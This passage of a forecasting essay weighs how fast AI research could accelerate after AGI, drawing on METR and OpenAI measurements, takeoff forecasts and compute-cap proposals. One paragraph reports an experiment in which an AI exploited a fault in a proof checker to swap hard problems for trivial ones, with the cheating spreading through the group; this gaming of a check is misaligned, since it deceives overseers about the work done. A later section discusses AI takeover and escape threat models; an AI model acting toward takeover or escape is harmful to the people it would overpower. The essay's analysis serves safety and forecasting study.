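The weaker part of his case is that environments are built slowly and by hand, because the company would run short of compute to train on the tasks before it ran short of builders. Suppose 60,000 of the 600,000 copies of the AGI built training tasks, each working day and night at the speed of Mechanize's engineer. They would finish about 250,000 tasks a week, or 6.5 million in six months. Mechanize estimates that the compute for training on one task costs about $2,400 over the task's lifetime, assuming five runs with 64 attempts each. Training on all 6.5 million would therefore cost almost $16 billion, not far below the $19 billion that Barber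 and Denain say OpenAI is projected to spend on R&D compute in 2026.

Reed's point about missing information is stronger. No number of AI engineers can write a reliable grader for drone designs if nobody has seen how the drones perform in battle. But AI companies already have many customers, and Reed himself expects them to gather the missing data by putting AIs to work throughout the economy. So his argument depends on how fast businesses adopt AI and share their data, and both could speed up once an AGI is on sale.

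Reed also considers an AI that is deployed with few skills but learns very quickly on the job. He objects that researchers couldn't tell good learning methods from bad ones without a varied set of real problems to test them on. That seems too pessimistic, because they could try each method on unfamiliar games, programming languages and scientific datasets, and measure how quickly the AI improved. An AI using the best method might still cope badly with elections, but it wouldn't have to start from nothing.

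### The evaluation problem

Even a company with plenty of practice tasks has to know whether its new model is better than the last. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. AI development needs tests that give frequent, precise feedback on general ability, keep working above the human level, and are quick to produce. Nobody knows how to make a set of tests that does all of this. They warn that self-improvement could stall or go wrong without such tests.

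Some tests are already too easy to measure much further progress. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Even a far better successor could score at most two percentage points higher on those FrontierMath problems and no higher on ExploitBench.

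AIs also exploit mistakes in the tests. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AIs had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems became too hard, one AI found a fault in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some of the others objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

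AIs could write new tests themselves, for example by having one AI set problems for another. A company could also use open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, which have no maximum score. Feedback on these goals is reliable but slow. A new model may propose a hundred drugs in a day, but finding out which work takes years, which is too long for a two-week test.

The problem is much less serious for AI research itself, where researchers can measure whether a new training method saves compute. That is another reason to expect narrow progress to come first. The problem would slow broad progress most in fields where people can't easily recognise a better answer.

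### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

All these worries would shrink if practice in mathematics and programming also made AIs better at other things, and there is some evidence that it does. OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Barber and Denain quote, wrote that models trained on many tasks of this kind spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning. Lambert's team also found that examples of following instructions improved their model's mathematics, which suggests that skills can transfer in the other direction too.

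Reed admits that reinforcement learning may carry over better than he thinks, but he argued in May 2026 that if it did, AI companies would have shown this by then. GPT-6 Astra, released four months later, is probably the best evidence against him. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that Genewein and colleagues cite as measuring true generalisation. It was also better at using ordinary computer programs than GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year. On one test, Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in about 40 minutes each, while Sol completed 65.7% in about 75 minutes each.

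But we can't tell from these scores how much carried over, because OpenAI doesn't say which tasks it used for training. Companies have been buying large numbers of practice tasks with spreadsheets, expense reports and customer databases, so the gains in computer use may come from direct practice. OpenAI could also have trained the model on many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3.

The people who build training tasks don't seem to expect skills to carry over easily from one subject to another. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year. That would make little sense if a few subjects were enough, or if nothing carried over, since no company could buy practice for every job. A researcher at a newer AI company, whom they also interviewed, wanted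 tasks that resemble one another and draw on common skills, which suggests that developers see practice carry over between related tasks.

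## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI companies already use AI for much of their own research, so outsiders can start to measure how much it speeds up that research. METR and OpenAI published the most detailed attempts in autumn 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

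METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

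Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says these models show more than a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace. He says someone who saw only the public models could argue that this was all that happened. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

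METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Reasoning models are one possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that three of four measures of AI ability had sped up, and attributed this to reasoning models. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, inside METR's baseline period, so they explain less of METR's result than of Epoch AI's.

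Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it said this evidence could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw "signs of life". The doubling therefore happened well before full automation, while people were still doing or directing the most important work.

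### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it either observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

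METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on observations of current models. The statement is partly a forecast, so it adds little to METR's measurement.

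### What AI can do without help

METR also tests how long a task AI can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Tadepalli's calculation used a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, so the trend has sped up by about a fifth. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks, but it suggests a much smaller acceleration than the one at Anthropic.

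AI did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is probably more like these tasks than like programming.

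OpenAI measured real work instead of tests. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents finish the research tasks that staff give them without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
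| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

### Why faster tasks don't mean equally fast research

Suppose agents instantly did 46% of a research team's work, and people did the rest at their old speed. The team would finish its work 1.85 times as fast. If the team had been spending half of each project waiting for experiments, and that wait stayed the same, the whole project would go only 1.3 times as fast.

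OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series, published in September, similarly says that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with measures such as code written or experiments run. It also reports that OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they discovered.

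Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies each researcher's output at least doubled. In a simple version of the argument, coding has a weight of one-third in research and an elasticity of substitution of 1 with other research work, so eight times the code makes research 8^(1/3), or 2, times as productive. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, the real increase in code is 2.7-fold and research becomes only 1.4 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

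Surveys have a different weakness, which is that a reported gain in speed can overstate the gain in the value of the work. METR (2026) asked technical workers about the two separately. They can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. If an engineer spends ten minutes having AI draw a chart that would have taken a day by hand, that looks like an enormous gain in speed, but the chart may be worth only about ten minutes of work.

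In May, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues used one of these surveys to estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research about 9% more productive. The feedback loop would need a gain of 15% per point to sustain itself.

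The 15% comes from two estimates. The first is how much models' scores rise with effective compute. When Cunningham and colleagues plotted models' scores against their training compute, models trained with ten times the compute scored about 15 points higher. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, algorithms that improve threefold a year add about seven points a year on fixed hardware.

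The second is the return to research, which they put at about 1. At that return, research effort has to triple every year for algorithms to keep improving threefold a year. In the past, growing staffs and chip stocks supplied that increase. Without that growth, the seven points that AI gains in a year would have to make research three times as productive. Each point would then have to raise research productivity by about 17%, or 15% as a continuously compounded rate, which is how they calculate it.

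The 9% figure is measured from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, its coding agent. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one well-known trial found that it slowed experienced programmers down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the survey published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

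The staff's figure of four, which Cunningham and colleagues consider too high, applies to people's work rather than to research as a whole. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has the same weight in research, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies research effort by about 1.6.

But the gain may not be spread evenly. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have added 19%, and the loop would already have passed the threshold.

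### Does METR's later finding change the picture?

METR measured how fast the models improved, which is better evidence than how productive the staff feel. Its result also implies that the pace of software progress more than doubled. Training compute was growing too, but METR is confident that its growth didn't accelerate, so software must account for the entire speedup.

The table assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year and that algorithms used to improve threefold. Effective compute then used to grow 12-fold a year. The first column covers the range of METR's estimates:

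| Rise in the index compared with its earlier pace | Effective compute, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Speed-up of algorithms alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 15× | 3.8× | 1.2× |
| 1.4× | 32× | 8× | 1.9× |
| 1.9× | 112× | 28× | 3.0× |
| 2.9× | 1,350× | 340× | 5.3× |

METR's main estimate is that algorithms (including better data and post-training) now improve about three times as fast as before. That makes the staff's estimate of a fourfold increase look less exaggerated than Cunningham and colleagues thought. Research productivity may even have more than tripled, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. But a 28-fold gain in a year is hard to believe, and part of it may come from models getting better at benchmarks in particular.

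The finding makes it more likely that the loop is close to sustaining itself, but it can't show that it already does. Anthropic's staff and chips kept growing during the period METR studied, and AI sped up progress on top of that growth. If the growth stopped, AI's help would first have to make up for the lost growth, and only the remainder would speed up progress.

The threshold may also have risen. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this compute out of their estimate of research effort because nobody outside the companies knows how much they use. If effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research may be lower than they assumed, and each point would then have to add more than 15%.

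### How to measure progress on fixed hardware

All of these measurements come from companies that were also adding hardware. Each year, the leading companies had more chips for training, experiments and running agents, and more money to buy chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026.

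The closest thing to a test on a fixed problem is an experiment that METR published in July. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. When people do this work, their labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. This suggests that the AIs of mid-2026 soon ran out of ideas. But the experiment was a single run, and the agents were improving a small model that could not help them with their research.

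A company could directly measure whether software progress speeds up on fixed hardware. It would give one team a fixed number of chips for all its work, including running agents, testing ideas and training models, and not let it hire anyone. The team would try to reach a set score on secret tests with less and less training compute. Each time it halved the compute needed, it would use the better algorithms to train a new model for its next round of research, with as much compute as it used to train the previous research model. If each halving took less time than the one before, progress would be speeding up.

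A second team, with the same number of chips, would keep the original model throughout. Comparing the two teams would separate the effect of better AI from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. It would also test the 15% figure directly. If that figure is right, a model ten points better should make the first team about four times as productive as the second. Both teams would have to check their algorithms in training runs of several sizes, because some improvements help much more in large runs than in small ones.

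The experiment would take a lot of computing power. A team with 1% of a fleet of 7 million H100e would need more than six months to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training once. The company would have to give the teams a much larger share of its chips or have them work with smaller models, which might be too weak to do useful research.

Companies could provide much of the evidence more cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how efficient their algorithms are at several scales, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster research would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

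The most useful number to know would probably be how fast AI gets more done per unit of compute. Tadepalli estimates that knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion happens, while knowing everything else in the model would remove 24%. Anthropic has at least part of the answer, since METR's team saw the company's internal estimates of algorithmic progress, but those estimates are among the evidence Anthropic redacted.

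## How long the delay would last

Suppose a strong superintelligence needs a million times as much effective compute as the first AGI, which is 20 doublings. Forethought estimates from Gundlach and colleagues' results that algorithmic efficiency has doubled every 7 months with growing training runs and every 13 months at constant compute. If AIs made this research ten times as fast, each doubling would take 0.7 or 1.3 months, and all 20 would take 14 or 26 months.

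The company's hardware would also grow. At fourfold a year, it would double every six months, which adds a sixth of a doubling each month. Combined with the faster algorithms, this gives 1.6 doublings a month and cuts the total to about 12.5 months. With the slower algorithms, the total falls to about 21 months.

Doubling times of 13 months and 7 months are both defensible. One reason to use 13 months is that training runs would grow only fourfold in a year even if AIs did ten years of research in that year, so scale-dependent algorithms would add little. But Gundlach's estimates leave out better data and reinforcement learning. Ho's estimate for all kinds of training is tenfold a year, and half that speed, to allow for fixed hardware, again means a doubling about every 7 months.

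The target and the speed-up matter more. This table gives the total in months, with hardware growing fourfold a year. The lower number in each cell assumes that algorithms would otherwise double every 7 months, and the higher number every 13:

| Gain in effective compute | Research 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 30 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand-fold | 17–25 | 6–11 | 2–4 |
| Million-fold | 34–50 | 12.5–21 | 4.5–8 |
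| Ten-million-fold | 39–59 | 15–25 | 5–9 |

By Greenblatt's conversion, a thousand-fold gain is probably enough if the first AIs already match the best human researchers. An AGI that was average at everything would need roughly a ten-million-fold gain. But an average AGI couldn't speed up research tenfold, so the last row is optimistic.

Hardware growth hardly matters if research is 30 times as fast. If research is only 3 times as fast, and algorithmic efficiency would double every 13 months without that speedup, hardware growth shortens the wait for a million-fold gain from over seven years to about four.

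The calculation assumes a constant pace, which the feedback loop would produce if r were exactly 1. It also excludes the time needed to train and test the final model once the last algorithm is ready. At 74 to 134 days per generation, this would add another two and a half to four and a half months.

### Published forecasts

The best-known forecasts cover different gaps. The table compares Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), Eli Lifland's forecast in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), and *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which published both *AI 2027* and the *AI Futures Model*.

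| Forecast | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AIs that can do all of AI research | AI vastly smarter than humans | Perhaps less than a year |
| *AI 2027* | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | About a year |
| Lifland | Full automation of a company's coding | AI far above the best humans at virtually everything | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 |
| *Twenty Years* | AGI in 2028–2032 | Superintelligence | 50% chance of takeoff by 2032, about 2050 at the latest |

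Aschenbrenner's argument is nearly the same as the calculation above. He assumed that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year (a doubling every 7 months) and that AIs would make this ten times as fast. Algorithms would then improve by five orders of magnitude in one year. He thought the tenfold speed-up was conservative, because he expected about a million times as much research effort, from perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. His estimate of the workforce is so large partly because he assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute. By the same count, the 600,000 copies in the December 2026 example would equal nearly 13 million people.

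Aschenbrenner expected the last tenth of a researcher's job to be hard to automate and thought it might take another year or two. On that schedule, the tenfold acceleration would come by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

He found an objection from his friend James Bradbury especially compelling. Bradbury asked why tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to the leading companies' progress if more research effort helps so much. One answer is that academics have few chips, but that supports argument (b), since each of the AIs would also have few chips.

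### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 was only the most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. In the model behind the scenario, hardware was fixed and each doubling in the pace of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took three months, the first five would take a little over eight months in total.

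In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this with a model built around research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The outcome depends on how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one, how quickly AIs' taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With median values and gains only in taste, each doubling in the pace of research takes 20% longer than the last, and five doublings take about 22 months. But doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

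Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how quickly AIs' taste improves. The group based the new estimate on how fast AIs had passed through the human range on other measures. That evidence is indirect, but the old model's rate had even less support because it came from a guess about a single step.

Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AIs that design chips, manufacture them and automate the wider economy. He also thought a company with plenty of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

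Lifland's demanding definition of superintelligence requires an AI to exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. By Greenblatt's figures for a profession of two million, that is ten standard deviations above the best person, and a million-fold gain yields only about six. Lifland also measures from an early point, when AIs can write all of a company's code but may still have poor research taste. Both choices make the period he measures longer than the one between full automation of AI research and strong superintelligence.

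Since then the AI Futures Project has made smaller changes to the length of the gap:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate its takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about 18 months. By July they put the pace at about 75%, which implies 16 months.
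- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added the time needed to retrain models. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

The expected starting date has moved much more. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR then published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution to this speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, one that makes a company's human researchers unnecessary, in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. As recently as August, Kokotajlo gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

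An earlier start could also mean a shorter gap. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations, feedback was at least as strong as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs that automated coding in 2027. AI that speeds up research a lot before it can do the whole job will probably speed it up a lot afterwards too. Still, a forecast that moves by a year or more between August and November deserves caution, especially when METR's own estimates range from 1.3 to 3 times.

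### Greenblatt's even odds

In a discussion under a post he wrote with Mallen, Ryan Greenblatt put the probability that software alone can produce a large acceleration at roughly 50%, though he gives no length for the delay. By "large" he means a gain of more than 500-fold in effective compute beyond the existing trend, or about five years of algorithmic progress. That threshold is not far below the smallest target in the calculation above, a thousand-fold gain.

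A reader had objected that AI has always progressed by scaling up chips, spending and algorithms together, and saw no reason for algorithms to start running away from the rest. Greenblatt answered with a calculation. Algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. Over the same year, hardware grows fourfold and research labour grows 1.6-fold, after allowing for duplicated work. He guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour a weight of 0.6. Total research effort then grows by:

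4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6 ≈ 2.3 times a year

If algorithms improve 3.5-fold while research effort grows 2.3-fold, each doubling of effort yields 1.5 doublings of efficiency. On fixed hardware only labour would grow, so we multiply 1.5 by 0.6 to get r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of labour, which is 0.9. (Greenblatt's first version contained an error, which another reader corrected.) Because r is below 1, progress would gradually slow.

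But if doubling the efficiency of training is worth two doublings of labour, as Davidson and Houlden assume, r becomes 1.8 and progress accelerates. Even odds seem fair because the calculation depends so heavily on one disputed factor. They are also roughly consistent with Davidson and Houlden's estimate of about a 60% chance of three years of AI progress within one year.

Neither calculation fully accounts for research that has to happen in sequence. If a discovery takes ten week-long experiments, each designed from the result of the last, a million AIs still need ten weeks. A July 2026 report on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page argues that limits of this kind could delay a singularity even after AIs have automated research. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project allows for them in his simulations. Each simulation has a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for the step from automated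 coding to an AI as good as top experts at virtually everything, and superintelligence would take longer.

### What would end a long delay

If software progress slowed sharply after AGI, the stock of chips would still grow. If it grew fourfold a year, hardware alone would provide a thousand-fold gain in five years and a million-fold gain in ten. At the latest worldwide rate of 2.6-fold a year, these gains would take about 7 and 14 years. Algorithms would presumably keep improving too. If they improved threefold a year, as they did before AI gave much help, and hardware grew 2.6-fold, the same gains would take about three and a half and seven years. A delay of decades would therefore require progress in both hardware and algorithms to slow a great deal.

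AIs could also speed up the growth of hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares three feedback loops, and gives these rough figures for each by itself:

| What AI improves | Wait before a gain takes effect | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
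| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude on Earth |

AIs could raise computing power without waiting for new factories by designing better chips that existing factories could make. In the past, each doubling of hardware research effort doubled computing power per dollar about five times. But AIs may find the work hard to learn, because chip engineers often pass their knowledge from master to apprentice and experiments take place in the physical world.

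Robots that built factories could expand production without any breakthroughs. Twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones, as long as raw materials held out. This loop is therefore the most likely of the three to accelerate, but it also starts last and takes years to have any effect.

Forethought considers it fairly plausible that software would improve rapidly, by about a thousandfold, and then slow down, with hardware driving later progress. If the AIs matched the best researchers at the start, the slowdown might not start until the delay was over.

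*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes what happens if software gives no such burst. Its slow-learning AGIs have to wait for a robot economy:

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| AGI | 2028–2032 |
| AGIs make robots useful for most work | 2030–2034 |
| The robot industry can support as much chip production as human industry | 2034–2039 |
| A thousand times as much chip production | 2044–2050 |

With a thousand times the compute, AIs could train each new model in a thousandth of the time. Even AIs that were bad at inventing would then do centuries of research in a few years and find whatever was missing.

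Readers thought this was too slow. One expected companies to mass-produce robots before AGI made them profitable, since investors had already put large sums into data centres in anticipation of future demand. The author replied that data centres existed before ChatGPT, but spending on them reached a trillion dollars a year only some years after the first profitable products. The weaker assumption is that the robot industry doubles every year for ten years in the last stage. If it doubled every two years, that stage would last until 2054–2059. So 2050 is a rough upper bound, and the author says elsewhere that takeoff won't come after 2060 without a ban or some other disruption.

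The post's forecast is less pessimistic than its title. Its timeline puts AGI no earlier than 2028, so a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032 implies at least a 50% chance that the delay lasts about four years or less.

The delay could be that short because someone might find a better method, such as efficient learning during use, at any time. The necessary chips would already be installed, so a company could train a model with the new method within weeks or months. But nobody can predict when such a discovery will happen, so a forecaster can reasonably expect a short delay and still allow for a very long one.

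Halstead gives less probability to long delays for the same reasons Lifland does. He thinks AI-driven growth in hardware makes it quite unlikely that the step from automated coding to an AI as good as top experts would take five years or more.

### Would a later AGI mean a shorter delay?

If AGI arrives later, it will have more hardware. Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that takeoff would then be extremely fast, because so much compute would have accumulated and because the first methods to reach AGI would probably waste most of it. In the AI Futures Project's model, however, early AGI went with fast takeoff. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the model was right about this.

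The length of the delay depends on why AGI was late. Suppose AGI arrived in 2033 instead of 2027. If the world's computing power grew 2.6-fold a year in between, there would be about 300 times as much of it. If AGI was late because nobody had found the right method, as Steven Byrnes expects, the first AGI might run on a tiny part of a company's chips. The company could then immediately train a successor with 300 times as much compute. That is more than eight of the ten doublings in a thousand-fold gain, so the delay might last only as long as one training run.

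If AGI came late because it needed 300 times as much hardware, there would be no such reserve, because the first AGI would already need one of the largest clusters in the world. Hardware would probably be growing more slowly by then, and researchers would have used up more of the easy improvements in software, so a later AGI would mean a longer delay.

Recent progress looks more like the second case, because developers have scaled up existing methods and used new chips as soon as they could get them. But a deliberate slowdown could produce the first case if it held back research while companies kept installing chips.

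### Danger before strong superintelligence

An AI could overpower humanity with skills such as hacking, weapons design and persuasion, a much narrower set than a strong superintelligence needs. It might also escape and build a more powerful AI that it controlled.

Greenblatt and Mallen call an AI "takeover-capable" if it would have more than a 25% chance of taking over, alone or with human allies, in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. A reader objected that current models may already meet this definition, because a company or hostile state with the only powerful AI would gain a huge advantage just by having time to develop better ones. Greenblatt agreed that the definition caused problems and offered another, in which the AI is so capable that governments and other institutions could no longer prevent a takeover by acting within a few months.

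They ask whether developers could build such an AI before AI labour had raised chip production more than tenfold above its trend. They think this is about 75% likely to be feasible, and about 60% likely to happen, assuming that AIs surpass top human experts before 2040. The two numbers are close because expanding chip production is slow, so a developer who could build the AI without waiting for more chips probably would.

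The number of chips could determine whether an AI can take over, since it might succeed with a million copies of itself but not with the thousand that the available chips can run. If developers needed far more chips, the rest of the world would also get a warning, because developers would have to sell AI labour to chipmakers and wait for new factories, and by then everyone could see what AI was doing to the economy. The Netherlands, as the home of ASML, would have some say in what happened next. A delay from slow research or long training runs gives no such warning, because all the work takes place inside one company.

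Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, said in November that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano described a possibility, and Mowshowitz notes that many people remain sceptical. But if Christiano is right, the dangerous period could begin years before Patel's date for superintelligence.

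There are also dangers besides AI takeover. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AIs able to replace human researchers could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, including new weapons and new ways for a small group to seize power. If the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, they write, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev.

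A superintelligence that shared human goals could help with some of these problems, but others would arise before it existed. A longer delay would give institutions more time to adapt, but they would also have to manage longer without that help.

### Limits on the size of training runs

Some proposals would slow AI progress by capping the compute in any single training run. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thousandth of the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra. The draft assumes that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years would produce a model that would take about 240 times the cap to train today. The draft would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, though it acknowledges that this is controversial.

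The cap looks more effective if algorithmic gains depend on scale. If algorithms double in efficiency only every 13 months at constant compute, they become about 25 times as efficient after five years, instead of 240 times. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than people had estimated, and that there is less need to ban and monitor research.

This is a good argument about human researchers before AGI, but it is weaker once AGI exists. Under a cap on the size of each run, hundreds of thousands of AI researchers could concentrate on finding the best algorithms for runs of that size, and the 700-fold saving on GPT-2 suggests that they would find improvements. A company would also still be free to do many runs, improve its data and use as many copies of its existing models as its chips can run.

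### Growing compute while slowing algorithms

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. According to Forethought, the plan would slow algorithmic progress while letting the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² FLOP by 2035.

Forethought doubts that the second half of the plan would work, because researchers would have to avoid discovering scale-dependent algorithms even as larger computers made them easier to find.

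A simpler difficulty is that even if algorithms stood still, hardware would provide a million-fold gain, from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP, within about nine years. That is as large as the gain in the calculation at the start of this section. The plan's scenario pauses AI at the level of top human experts, so it doesn't rely on slow algorithms alone. But the pause would have to hold while the world had far more chips than such AIs needed, and if it failed, the remaining delay could be very short. In the plan's favour, inspectors can count chips and data centres much more easily than ideas.

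The AI Futures Project has since turned to the idea of reducing the compute available for AI development, most recently in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, from November. Suppose a government cut a company's compute for experiments to a tenth. If labour and experiments have equal weight in the formula for research with two inputs, research would become about three times slower with an elasticity of 1. It would become about nine times slower with an elasticity of 0.71, close to the figure from manufacturing, if AIs have already multiplied research labour a thousandfold. So the policy would slow research most if experiments are a severe bottleneck, but in that case the delay would probably be long even without it.
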